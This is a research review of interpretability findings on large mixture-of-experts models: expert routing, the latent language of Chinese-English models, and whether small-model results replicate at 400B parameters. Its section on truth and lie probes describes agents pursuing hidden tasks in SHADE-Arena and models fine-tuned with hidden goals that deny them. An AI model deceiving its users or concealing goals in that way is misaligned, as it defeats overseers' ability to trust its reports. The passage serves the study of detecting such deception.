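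These are good controlled tests, but the effect is small, with the largest differences in the score around 0.06, which for DeepSeek R1 would be about half an expert out of eight. Much of the overlap remained when a word changed its meaning, so the word itself or its grammatical role must matter more than its sense. Olson and colleagues also report that the effect grows with model size, except in Llama 4 Scout. Six models from three families can't establish this trend, because the larger ones also differ in their training and number of experts.

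Olson and colleagues' case study of DeepSeek R1 is more ambitious but less reliable. They recorded 200,000 tokens while R1 worked through a simulated science problem, then trained an SAE with 28,672 features on layer 7. One feature was active on "Wait", "probably", "bet" and "attempt", which suggested doubt about the current approach, and a few experts processed most of these tokens. From this and similar cases, they conclude that experts also specialise in patterns of reasoning.

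The team's own tables suggest that expert 136 may simply process many tokens in this task, instead of having a special role in doubt. It is among the five most frequent experts for eight of the ten tokens listed for the "Wait" feature. But it is also among the top five for all ten tokens of a feature chosen for "UUID", a kind of identification number, whose other tokens include "formatted", "frequencies" and "854". To show that the expert has a special role in doubt, the team would have to compare these rates with how often it is used overall, then remove it and see whether R1 reconsiders less often.

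Wang, Lu and colleagues recorded routing on nine sets of questions covering mathematics, science, medicine, law, finance, code and general knowledge. They measured specialisation as the KL divergence between expert use within a set and even use, and isolation as one minus the average similarity between a set's routing and that of the other sets. The table shows averages over the nine sets, and its last column is the share of ten-token stretches in which at least one expert processed all ten tokens.

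| Model | Experts per layer | Specialisation | Isolation | Same expert for ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 128 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.69% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 128 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.60% |
| GLM-4.6 | 160 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.46% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 256 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.73% |

If the measure uses natural logarithms, Qwen3-235B's score of 0.76 is equivalent to each set using about 60 of the 128 experts equally. DeepSeek R1's score corresponds to about 200 of 256. A model that always used the same eight experts for a subject would score 2.8 with 128 experts and 3.5 with 256. The last column is also strong evidence against subject specialists, because the subject rarely changes within ten tokens but the experts nearly always do.

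The two Qwen3 models have almost identical specialisation scores despite an eightfold difference in size, so the family seems to matter more than the number of parameters. Sparser routing didn't bring more specialisation either, as DeepSeek R1 has the sparsest routing and the lowest score. Training may explain the difference. DeepSeek-V3's training included a small penalty for using experts unevenly within a single text, which discourages reserving a few experts for one subject, while Alibaba balanced the use of Qwen3's experts over much larger batches. A finding about experts in Qwen3-30B may carry over to Qwen3-235B but not to DeepSeek R1.

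These comparisons mix subject with format, since a programming task and a medical exam question differ in both, and Zhou and colleagues found that format matters a lot. The comparisons also describe only which experts a model uses. Engmann, Adriano and Giese warn in *From Observation to Intervention* that researchers often treat such statistics as evidence of what would happen if they removed an expert, but rarely test this.

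Wang, Lu and colleagues tried an intervention, but only on Qwen3-30B. They fine-tuned it on medical and legal text while pushing the router towards experts that their measures had linked to those subjects, and accuracy rose from 66% to 94%. It would take a matched run without the push to separate the effect of the routing from that of the extra text.

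## The language Chinese–English models work in internally

gpt-oss-20b routed "overseas" and two Chinese words for it through the same experts, so the model apparently treats them as nearly the same thing partway through its layers. This raises a question about DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, which are trained on a lot of both Chinese and English. When such a model answers a question in French, do its middle layers work in English, in Chinese, or in a representation not specific to any language?

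A model's latent working language is the language whose words its middle layers most resemble while it processes text in another language. This can differ from the language of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. For example, a model could write all its reasoning in Chinese while its middle layers most resembled English. Anyone can see which language the written reasoning is in, but researchers have to infer the latent language from activations, separately for each token.

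A probe or steering vector made from English text will work on Chinese text only to the extent that the model represents the two languages alike. A model that relied on English internally might bring English vocabulary, grammar and metaphors into its answers in other languages.

### The English stage in Llama-2

Most later studies use or adapt a method from *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), which studied Meta's Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The models' training text was 89.7% English and only 0.13% Chinese, though that came to 2.6 billion tokens of Chinese.

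The method needs prompts with an obvious next token that belongs to only one language. Many tokens are shared between languages, such as "an", which is common in English, French and German. The team therefore searched Llama-2's vocabulary for single-token Chinese words with single-token English translations, and found 139. They used these words in three tasks. In the translation task, the prompt gives four foreign words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth word without one. In the repetition task, the model must copy a Chinese word. In the cloze task, it must fill in the missing word in a description, for example of a ball.

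For each layer j, they applied the logit lens at the prompt's last token:

P(language ℓ at layer j) = softmax(U hⱼ), read at token t_ℓ

where hⱼ is the rescaled residual stream after layer j, U is the model's output matrix, and t_ℓ is the right answer in language ℓ. For Chinese and English this gives two probabilities per layer, which don't have to add up to one.

One translation prompt ends with the French word "fleur", the Chinese name for the Chinese language and an opening quotation mark, so the correct next token is 花. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the lens gave "flower" as the top token in the later middle layers and 花 only near the end. The table shows the average pattern for translation into Chinese in the 70-billion-parameter model, which has 80 layers.

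| Layers | Uncertainty about the next token | Leading language | Token energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits, out of a possible 15 | none | about 20% |
| 41–70 | 1 to 2 bits | English | about 20% |
| 71–80 | low | Chinese | rises to 30% |

Token energy measures how closely the residual stream aligns with the vocabulary's output vectors, relative to how closely those vectors align with one another. A token energy of 20% means that much of the residual stream lies in directions that have little effect on the next-token scores.

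The pattern was similar in all three sizes and in the cloze task. In the repetition task, Chinese rose together with English, while English still rose before German, French and Russian. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the vocabulary explains the difference. All the Chinese words they used were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. If they are right, a model with more Chinese words in its vocabulary may have a weaker English stage for that reason alone. DeepSeek-V3's vocabulary is four times the size of Llama-2's, so this could affect any comparison between the two models.

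### Concepts that lie nearer to English

Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's middle layers hold concepts that lie nearer to English words than to words in other languages because most of the training text was English. They prefer this explanation to the one in which the model translates the prompt into English, processes it in English and translates the answer back.

An invented example with two dimensions shows the difference. Let the first dimension measure how flower-like something is and the second its language, with Chinese positive and English negative. Suppose the output vector for "flower" is (9, −4) and the one for 花 is (6, 8). A middle-layer vector of (1, 0) represents the concept but no language. It gives "flower" a score of 9 and 花 a score of 6, and softmax turns this gap of 3 into odds of about 20 to 1. The logit lens would therefore give the English word a probability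 of about 95%, even though the vector's language dimension is zero. If later layers add 1 to the language dimension, the scores become 5 and 14, making 花 far more likely.

The low token energy in the middle layers fits this account, since those layers evidently carry a lot besides a candidate next word. But the lens can't establish that the rest is a language-free concept, because it doesn't detect anything the output matrix ignores. It best detects content that is already close to the form the output layer uses, so the model may have worked out a lot in the early layers even though the lens shows almost nothing there.

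One remedy is the tuned lens, which passes each layer's activation through a small transformation, trained to predict the final layer's activation, before decoding it. Wendler and colleagues decided against it because it is trained to predict the final Chinese word and so could hide an earlier English stage.

*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) examines how much the choice of method matters by applying three methods to the same activations in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The first two are the logit lens and the tuned lens. The third fits a cluster to each language's activations at every layer, then calculates which cluster a new activation most probably belongs to.

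On exam questions in ten non-English languages, the ordinary lens gave English a large share of the probability, while the tuned lens and the cluster method mostly favoured the language of the question. This difference was especially clear for Llama-3.1. In the more multilingual Apertus-8B, when the cluster method picked a language other than the question's, that language was almost never English. The team also followed two models through training. In both, the lens and the cluster method rarely agreed on the leading language at any point.

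The cluster method could still be wrong, because it learns from activations on text in each language and may simply detect which language the model is reading. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth to settle the matter. But a claim that a model works in English is much weaker if it rests only on the ordinary logit lens, the method that leans most towards English.

### Models trained on Japanese

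If the English stage comes from the training text, a model trained on a different mix of languages should have a different intermediate stage. Japanese models are a fairly good test of this because their developers have published how much of the training text is in each language. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng et al., 2024) compares three 13-billion-parameter models: Llama-2; Swallow, which is Llama-2 with further training on 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese; and LLM-jp, trained from scratch on equal amounts of Japanese and English.

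They used 166 words, most of which take several tokens in at least some of the models. To score a word at layer j, they fed its tokens to the model one at a time and multiplied the probabilities that the lens gave at that layer:

P(word) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

When producing Japanese, Llama-2 again used English as an intermediate language. Swallow's middle layers gave noticeable probability to both English and Japanese. In LLM-jp, Japanese dominated, and English was nearly absent in the repetition and cloze tasks.

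The results for French and Chinese, neither of which is a main language of these models, are more relevant to Chinese–English models. LLM-jp's middle layers favoured Japanese over English when producing Chinese, but English over Japanese when producing French. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a model with two strong languages internally uses the one closer to the output language. Swallow was an exception when translating between French and Chinese, as Japanese was more probable for French output than for Chinese.

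Characters shared by Chinese and Japanese weaken the Chinese result. The team chose words that are written differently in the two languages, but their example, the word for "principle", is 原則 in Japanese and 原则 in Chinese. If a model splits these words into characters, the first token is the same and only the second differs. Some of the probability counted as Japanese could therefore come from a model that is about to write Chinese. European languages have the same problem when words share their first letters, so Wendler and colleagues discarded words that began with the same token as their English translation.

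Zhong and colleagues also tried a few questions whose answers depend on culture, such as the month the school year starts in Japan. The middle layers favoured answers that fit the culture of the latent language, and later layers shifted towards the correct answer. If this holds more widely, the latent language affects the content of a model's intermediate answers as well as their wording, but so few questions can't show how often this happens.

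### Whole sentences instead of single words

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, studied models writing full sentences rather than translating single nouns. They had four models write 720 sentences each and used the logit lens to check whether each word's English equivalent appeared in earlier layers. As Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the words for "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared first in English, but grammatical words such as "du" and "le" did not. In general, nouns and verbs were the most likely to appear first in English.

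For Mandarin, the share of words with an English stage was 71% in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Aya is the only one its developers deliberately trained on Mandarin, one of the 23 languages it covers. Schut and colleagues suggest that multilingual training reduces the English stage and that larger models may also rely on it less. The second idea doesn't fit their results well. Aya has half as many parameters as Llama but a lower share, and Mixtral, which they call a smaller model, has more parameters than Llama (141 billion in total) and a higher share.

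The method also tests only for English. For a Chinese–English model, the important comparison is between English and Mandarin, but the method can't show whether a Mandarin equivalent appeared while the model was writing French.

### Conflicting results on Qwen

Researchers have tested Alibaba's Qwen models more than any other Chinese–English models, and their findings conflict. The earliest finding comes from Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), whose *Getting More from Less* is mainly about improving multilingual performance. They applied the logit lens to Qwen1.5 and found no English in its intermediate layers, whereas Mistral-7B, an English-centred model, went through English before producing Chinese, Japanese or Russian.

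Later work often relies on this result as a counterexample, but the evidence for it is thin. Zhang and colleagues report it in one sentence, without a figure or numbers, and don't describe what appeared in place of English. They tested Qwen1.5 models with 1.8 to 14 billion parameters on tasks with only two or three possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative". The result could mean that the models pass through a Chinese stage, that they have no language stage, or that the lens can't decode their middle layers.

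*Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) offers contrary evidence. It tests whether Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and LLM-jp-3 perform better when they keep to one latent language. The researchers added long passages about Japanese, English-speaking or Chinese-speaking culture to the prompt to disturb the latent language, then measured accuracy on translation and on questions about geography and culture. To identify the latent language, they scored each candidate language by how abruptly the predictions changed between layers whenever the next layer's top token was in another language, and chose the one with the lowest score.

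By this score, English was the leading language for Qwen2.5 in 33 of 35 settings on the culture questions. In the two exceptions, both the questions and the inserted text were in Chinese. However, Qwen2.5 answered at most 1% of the Chinese questions and 0% of the Japanese ones correctly, in rounded figures. It answered 25% to 33% of the English questions correctly, but English activations are expected there. The model therefore almost always failed in the settings that could reveal a hidden English stage. The score is also an odd way to identify the leading language, because it measures how abrupt the changes are, not how often each language comes first.

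The study's main conclusion is that a consistent latent language isn't always necessary for good performance. Lower scores mean more consistency, so if consistency helped, scores would correlate negatively with accuracy. For English questions with English inserted text, the correlation was −0.97 in LLM-jp-3 and +0.98 in Gemma 3. Each figure comes from only five amounts of inserted text, so neither is very reliable, but they don't support a general rule.

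Evidence on Qwen3 also mostly points to English as the internal language. *LinguaMap* (2026) reports that English dominates most layers of Qwen3-8B when the prompts are in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. Only French partly recovers, after layer 25. In the 64-layer Qwen3-32B, English dominates early on whatever the input language, and the target language becomes more probable only after layer 55, much like Llama-2's late switch. The five languages don't include Chinese, Qwen3's other main language, so the result doesn't show whether the model also uses English internally for Chinese prompts.

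*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) uses tasks closer to real use. It applies the logit lens to Qwen3 as the model works on difficult science questions, competition mathematics and programming tasks, with 30 to 50 prompts for each. The researchers inspected the decoded tokens by hand and found a lot of Chinese. They couldn't count it because Chinese and Japanese share so many characters, so they reported only English versus everything else.

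These findings may be compatible. LLM-jp used Japanese internally when producing Chinese and English when producing French, and Qwen3 could likewise use English for European languages and some Chinese elsewhere. Chinese tokens may also appear often in Qwen3's middle layers only because they are short and cover many meanings. A better test would have the model translate from French to Russian and record the probability of the equivalent Chinese and English words at each layer. Since neither language is in the prompt or the answer, whichever one appeared would have to come from the model itself.

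### Swapping the language and the concept

The logit lens shows what a vector resembles and not what the model uses it for. Activation patching can test the second question. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, ran Llama-2-7B on two translation prompts at once. One asked for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the other for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They copied the residual stream at the last token of the first prompt into the same place in the second, one layer at a time, and looked at the answer:

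| Layer of the patch | Most probable answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) |
| 12–16 | "limone" ("lemon" in Italian) |
| 17–31 | "libro" ("book" in Italian) |

Before layer 12, the copied vector contained neither the output language nor the concept. From layer 12 it contained the language, so the answer changed to Italian, but the model still took the concept from the second prompt. From about layer 16 it contained both. Averages over 200 pairs of prompts followed the same pattern.

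The residual stream therefore already contains the output language by the time the logit lens starts to show an English word, around the middle of this model's 32 layers. A vector that resembles "lemon" also encodes that the answer should be in Italian. This is evidence against the view that the model finishes its work in English before determining the output language. The order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues cite a study of factual recall by Fierro and others that found the reverse.

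They then tested whether each language has its own version of a concept. Suppose the vector for a word is the sum of a concept part c and a language part lᵢ. Averaging over k languages gives

(1/k) Σ (c + lᵢ) = c + (1/k) Σ lᵢ

so the concept survives intact. If concept and language were inseparable, the average should be a useless mixture. The team averaged the vectors for one word over five pairs of input and output languages and patched the result into a French-to-Chinese prompt, at the word to be translated. The probability of the right Chinese word went up. It didn't go up when they averaged over different example lists with the same two languages, so the variety of languages seems to be what helped.

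Averaging the vectors also helped in Llama-2-70B, Qwen1.5-7B and several other models. The Qwen result is probably the best causal evidence on a Chinese–English model, and it is more solid than the logit-lens finding on the same family. It rules out a separate store of concepts for each language, but it doesn't rule out an English stage. A model that converted every foreign word into English would also pass the test, because all five vectors would then contain the same English word.

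Schut and colleagues' steering experiments bear on this remaining possibility. They computed steering vectors for topics such as animals from text in five languages, then used them to steer sentences in each language toward those topics. Vectors from English text generally worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. If the concept space were neutral, vectors from every language should work about equally well. But these models were trained on far more English than any other language, so English text may give a cleaner estimate of the same concept. Repeating the experiment on Qwen3 with English and Chinese vectors would help separate these explanations, since a Chinese–English model should have learned both languages well.

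*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) combines patching with the logit lens and adds up the probability of all tokens in a script, rather than relying on hand-picked answer words. When the model translates from English into Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, the total for the Latin alphabet is about 0.50 up to layer 15 and reaches 0.94 by layer 19. The total for English function words peaks at 0.47 in layer 22 and falls to 0.03 by layer 33. For translation into Russian, the Cyrillic total stays at or below 0.10 until layer 23, then rises to 0.38 in layer 24 and 0.97 in layer 33. The total for Chinese characters also starts to rise at layer 24.

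Patching, a causal method, gave mostly the same starting layers as the lens, which is reassuring. The paper concludes that the model first defaults to English and the Latin alphabet and settles on the actual target later. But the source language in these examples is English, so the English words in the middle layers could partly be left over from the prompt.

### Suppressing a Chinese feature

Qwen models sometimes slip into Chinese in the middle of an answer in another language. The *Qwen-Scope* team used SAE features to study and reduce this. To find the features for a language, they ranked them by

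v = μ − γ

where μ is a feature's average activation on text in that language and γ its average on text in all the others. In one answer to an English prompt, a Qwen3 model suddenly wrote Chinese, and feature 6159, a Chinese-language feature, was highly active. When the team suppressed it, the answer stayed in English.

The team also measured the effect beyond this single example. In five models, the encoder's value for the Chinese feature rose gradually over the tokens before a switch and peaked at the first Chinese token. Subtracting λd, a multiple of the feature's direction, from the residual stream just before the switch made Chinese less frequent, and a larger λ had a larger effect. Subtracting an English feature made almost no difference, so the effect wasn't due to disturbing the residual stream alone.

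The team then built the suppression into training so that users wouldn't have to intervene during every answer. They penalized the model whenever text in other languages activated the Chinese features more than usual. The table gives the percentage of answers that switched to Chinese.

| Model | Training examples | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best other method | With feature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
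| Qwen3-1.7B | 210,000 | 0.81% | 0.53% | 0.22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 110,000 | 0.68% | 0.49% | 0.31% |
| Qwen3-8B | 210,000 | 0.96% | 0.70% | 0.66% |
| Qwen3-8B | 110,000 | 0.83% | 0.67% | 0.62% |

With the larger training set, the penalty cut switches by 72% in the smaller model. It was much less effective in Qwen3-8B, where it beat the best alternative by only 0.04 to 0.05 percentage points, or about one answer in 2,000 to 2,500. Scores on general benchmarks changed by less than three points. Nothing here suggests that the method would work better in a model a hundred times larger, and its weaker effect at 8 billion parameters than at 1.7 billion is discouraging.

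The same method also reduced switches to Russian and Korean, which were rarer to begin with. With ordinary fine-tuning on 210,000 examples, Qwen3-8B switched to Chinese in 0.96% of answers, to Korean in 0.43% and to Russian in 0.16%. Chinese is evidently the language this model switches to most readily. The experiment shows that the feature helps control what Qwen writes, but not that Chinese is its latent working language, because the team subtracted the feature at the final layer, where the model is about to choose a word. In Llama-2, the output language has already replaced English by then. To learn whether the middle layers depend on Chinese, the team would have to suppress a Chinese feature there and see whether reasoning in other languages gets worse.

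### Written reasoning in Chinese

An experiment with Qwen3-8B suggests that two of the model's 36 layers can strongly affect the language of its written reasoning. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) starts from a version of the model fine-tuned to reason in Chinese and replaces a block of its middle layers with the corresponding layers of another version. Replacing layers 13 to 22 caused about 60% of the Chinese reasoning to revert to English, so the researchers settled on replacing layers 13 to 20, leaving layers 21 and 22 in place.

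This makes the language of a written chain of thought an unreliable guide to the rest of the computation. When Qwen3-8B reasons in Chinese or English, that doesn't show that it represents the problem in the same language. To find out, researchers would have to measure the latent language at every token of the reasoning. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* is a start, but it has difficulty telling Chinese from Japanese. Researchers would have to solve that first, for instance by counting only characters used in just one of the two languages.

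### Models above 100 billion parameters

Mixtral-8x22B seems to be the only model of this size in any of these studies, and Mistral didn't train it for Mandarin. The largest Chinese-built model with a published result appears to be Qwen3-32B. No one seems to have tested which language DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 or GLM-5 works in internally. Claims that these models "think in Chinese" or "think in English" are therefore guesses based on much smaller related models or on the text the models write.

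The amount of computing required doesn't explain the gap. At the speed Goodfire reached on Kimi K2 Thinking, a node would process 350 translation prompts of 60 tokens each, or 21,000 tokens, in 1.5 seconds. For DeepSeek R1, which is on NDIF's list of models, the last-token activations from all 61 layers would take up 0.3 GB. The output matrix needed for the logit lens is another 1.8 GB at 16 bits, so the analysis itself could run on a laptop. Repeating Dumas and colleagues' first patching experiment, with 200 pairs of prompts and a patch at each layer, would mean processing about 730,000 tokens, which would take the node just under a minute.

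Preparing the words would take longer. A fair set would need Chinese and English words that are each a single token in DeepSeek's vocabulary, and French and Russian translations that don't start with the same token as the English word. Researchers would also have to decide which vector to decode in DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, since neither model has a single residual stream.

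## Small-model findings tested on models of 400 billion parameters and more

Researchers have measured many properties of small models, such as the latent working language, that they apparently have not measured in DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2. They have tested a few other findings at least once on a model of this size, though some of those tests establish much more than others.

### Three strengths of replication

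Researchers who report that a finding also holds in a larger model may mean one of three things. The weakest claim is that the same measurement gives the same pattern, for example that a probe for lies works on both models. A stronger claim is that the same intervention has the same effect, for example that copying one vector changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris" in both. The strongest claim is that both models have the same circuit, meaning that attention heads and neurons with matching roles pass information in the same order.

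None of these results guarantees the next. A probe can read information that the larger model never uses. Two models can both switch their answer to "Paris" even if two attention heads supply the location in one model and forty supply it in the other.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways a mechanism may be similar in two models. It may do the same job, appear at the same point in training, sit at the same depth, interact with other components in the same way, or correspond to the same structure in the weights. Trott found that larger models start attending to the previous token earlier in training and attend to it more strongly at their peak. Outsiders can't trace this development in DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K3 because their developers released no intermediate checkpoints.

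The table shows which of the three strengths each finding in this section has reached. None has reached the third in a model with about 400 billion parameters or more.

| Finding | Tested at about 400B or more on | Strongest replication there |
|---|---|---|
| Probes can detect lies | Qwen3.5-397B, Kimi K3 | same measurement |
| Some attention heads continue repeated patterns | no model (largest: Llama-2-70B) | none |
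| A few heads supply a vector for the current task | no model | none |
| Models look up a character's beliefs by reference | Llama-3.1-405B | same intervention |
| A few experts cause extreme activations, and performance depends on them | DeepSeek R1 | same intervention |
| Those experts sustain attention sinks | no model (largest: Qwen3-30B-A3B) | none |

### The sizes of the models that papers study

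Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also took the largest model in each of the 184 papers they surveyed and compared the median size with that of open-weight models released in the same period. The median released model was 2.7 times as large as the median studied model in 2019 and 2020, and 10.3 times as large by 2024. All the papers came from the reference list of one review, so the sample may not be typical, and it predates DeepSeek-V3.

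There seems to be no newer count, but recent papers suggest that the gap persists. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, notes that researchers validate new SAE designs mainly on models with 1 or 2 billion parameters. For models above 10 billion, it lists Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 as the main open resources, and neither family includes a model with more than 27 billion parameters.

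Hardware often limits the size of the models researchers can test. For each of seven model families, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) used the largest recent model that would run on a single A100, the biggest GPU available to the researchers. It therefore used gpt-oss-20b instead of gpt-oss-120b, and no model larger than Gemma-3-27B.

### Probes for truth and lies

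Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark popularised a simple test of whether a model represents truth. The version in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) applies a linear probe to the residual stream at the last token before the model answers "True" or "False". If the probe works on new statements, a single direction separates true statements from false ones. Goldowsky-Dill and others later trained a similar probe to detect lies by Llama 3.3 70B, and *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced the probe on the same model.

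*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test on larger models. The researchers trained probes on nine models, including Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3, using 163,016 conversations, half of which contained a lie. In most conversations, the assistant answers a question truthfully or falsely, and the user then asks something like "Did you answer accurately?" The researchers filled in the assistant's reply, "Yes" or "No". "Yes" is a lie after a false answer and "No" is a lie after a true one, so a probe can't succeed by recognising the word alone. The labels depend only on the text, so the same data works for every model, which makes comparisons between sizes fairer.

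They then tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, where an agent works on an ordinary task and in some runs also has instructions to pursue a hidden one. After each action, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for. They compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No", which cancels out anything in the context that affects both. The strongest probes reached an AUC of 0.987. Probes generally did better on larger models.

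This result replicates the finding that lies can be detected from a model's activations, but it is weaker evidence that a single linear direction represents lying. Probes with more capacity did better, and the most elaborate one is a small transformer that reads many tokens at six layers. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite other work in which different kinds of deception were represented differently or along several directions at once. A single direction may therefore be too simple a description for large models, and perhaps for small ones too.

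Most of the training text also came from other models, so a probe might respond to any false statement the model reads, whether or not the model would have made it. A further experiment gives some evidence against this. It used two models fine-tuned to have different hidden goals. Both denied having a particular goal, but only one was lying. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but the probe still distinguished them with an AUC of 0.995, which it can't have learned to do from the text alone.

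None of these experiments changed the activations to see whether the model would lie less, so the replication stops at the first level. When DeLeeuw and colleagues steered smaller Llama models, the models still lied. The vLLM-Lens developers also ran lie-detection probes on DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, but they reported only how long the runs took.

### Induction heads and function vectors

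An induction head continues patterns that have already appeared in the text. If a document contains "Kimi K3" and later "Kimi" again, the head attends to the token after the first "Kimi" and makes "K3" more likely. Researchers worked out the whole circuit in two-layer models without feed-forward networks. A head in the first layer marks each token with the token before it, and a head in the second layer attends to tokens whose mark matches the current token.

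*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) extended the idea to larger models but changed the definition. Feed-forward layers make it much harder to analyse the weights directly, so the paper counts any head that shows the copying behaviour as an induction head, then gives separate evidence that these heads match the original circuit. A later study that uses only the behavioural definition replicates the finding at the first level, although the original result was at the third.

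The largest such test found is in *FlexModel* (2023), which introduced software for studying models spread over several GPUs and demonstrated it by searching Llama-2-70B for induction heads on four A100s. The model received 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. During the repeat, an induction head should attend to the token 49 places back, which followed the current token the first time. Each head's score is its average attention to that position.

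A function vector represents a task, such as naming a country's capital. When a prompt lists several countries with their capitals and ends with "Peru:", a small number of attention heads supply this vector. Adding it to a run with no examples can make the model name a capital anyway. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found that the heads with the largest effect in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, attended mostly to the answers in the examples. Some were also induction heads, but others didn't respond to repeated random tokens. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) likewise found that function vector heads and induction heads are distinct but correlated, in models such as Pythia and Llama 2 with up to 7 billion parameters.

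There seems to be no published test of either finding on DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, Qwen3-235B, gpt-oss-120b or Llama-3.1-405B. The induction test would be easy to run, since a hundred sequences of 100 tokens take under two minutes even at 100 tokens per second. However, it needs software that saves attention patterns, and fast inference engines don't save them.

Finding function vectors takes more work because researchers have to test the effect of each attention head separately. Pythia-6.9B has 1,024 heads, DeepSeek-V3 has 7,808 and Llama-3.1-405B has 16,128. Testing each head in DeepSeek-V3 on 100 prompts of 50 tokens would require processing 39 million tokens. This would take 46 minutes on one node at the speed Goodfire reached on Kimi K2 Thinking, but four and a half days at 100 tokens per second. vLLM-Lens, the obvious fast tool, requires extra code to access individual heads.

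### How models keep track of beliefs

The most thorough replication on a model of this size uses stories to test how models track what characters believe. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave models short stories and asked what a character believes a container holds. In one example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. If neither can see the other, the right answer to what Bob believes the cup holds is "unknown".

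Many smaller models can't do this reliably. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 72% of the questions correctly in the basic version, but 31% when the story also specified who could see whom. Only three of the fifteen models tested scored above 80% on both versions: Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-405B. The team did its detailed analysis on Llama-3-70B, which is already fairly large for a "small" model.

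According to Prakash and colleagues, the model retrieves the word "coffee" only once a question requires it, rather than carrying it forward through the story. It marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. When the question arrives, it uses these marks to identify the right drink, then looks back to that place in the story and fetches the word. The researchers call this a lookback.

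Activation patching gives striking evidence for this account. In the original story the right answer was "coffee", the second drink. In another story it was "tea", the first drink. The team copied the residual stream at the last token of the second story into the first:

| Layer of the patch in Llama-3-70B | Answer |
|---|---|
| 34–52 | "beer" |
| after 56 | "tea" |

"Beer" was not the right answer to either question. It was the first drink in the original story, so the copied vector must have represented something like "the first drink". The vector contained the word itself only after layer 56.

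A similar experiment tested sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions". Changing the activations of such a sentence in layers 10 to 23 affected the answer, but changing them in other layers did not. Changing the activations of the later question affected the answer only after layer 31. In the layers between, only changing both at once affected it. This would be expected if the model keeps two copies of a reference and has to match them, because changing only one copy breaks the match.

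The team repeated the patching experiments on Llama-3.1-405B through NDIF, using the same stories, 80 pairs per experiment and 8-bit weights. They report finding the same mechanism. This replication is at the second level and is quite demanding, because the theory predicts answers like "beer" that would be hard to get by accident.

It doesn't reach the third level. On Llama-3-70B, the team also searched for the small part of each vector that carries the reference and for the attention heads that read it. They lacked the computing resources to run the first search on the 405-billion-parameter model, and they analysed heads only in the 70-billion-parameter one.

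Even within Llama-3-70B, the same procedure may not always use the same components. The team also tested BigToM, an existing set of more natural stories, and found similar effects at similar layers. But the parts of the vectors that carried the references were significantly different from those in the team's own stories. If one model can run the same procedure in different subspaces, two models may well do so too.

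The result also has a narrow scope. With three characters instead of two, none of the three models could consistently solve the version that specifies who can see whom. Llama-3.1-405B and Llama-3-70B are dense models from the same family, so the test varied little besides size. Qwen2.5-14B, which also showed the mechanism, is dense too, and nobody seems to have tried these experiments on a large MoE model.

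### Extreme activations and super experts

In many language models, a few activations are up to 100,000 times larger than the rest. They often occur at the first token. Attention heads also give this token a large share of their attention, even when it means very little. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

A common explanation is that heads sometimes have nothing useful to do. A head gives token i the weight

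wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

where sᵢ measures how well the token matches what the head is looking for. The weights must add up to one, so the head can't simply ignore everything. It can, however, put most of its weight on a token from which it copies almost nothing, and the extreme activation makes the first token suitable for this.

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, traced extreme activations in MoE models to a few "super experts". They recorded each expert's largest output value. An expert counted as super if this value was in the top 0.5% across all experts and more than a tenth of the overall maximum, and if its layer helped to form the extreme activations. They then removed these experts and measured performance on science questions, mathematics and programming, using different programming tests for the two models.

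| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Super experts | 3 | 10 |
| Layers (counting from 0) | 1–3 of 48 | 8–35 of 61 |
| Average score, full model | 69.4 | 75.6 |
| Without super experts | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Without as many random experts | 69.3 | 75.5 |
| Perplexity with and without super experts | 8.7 and 59.9 | 3.3 and 5.2 |

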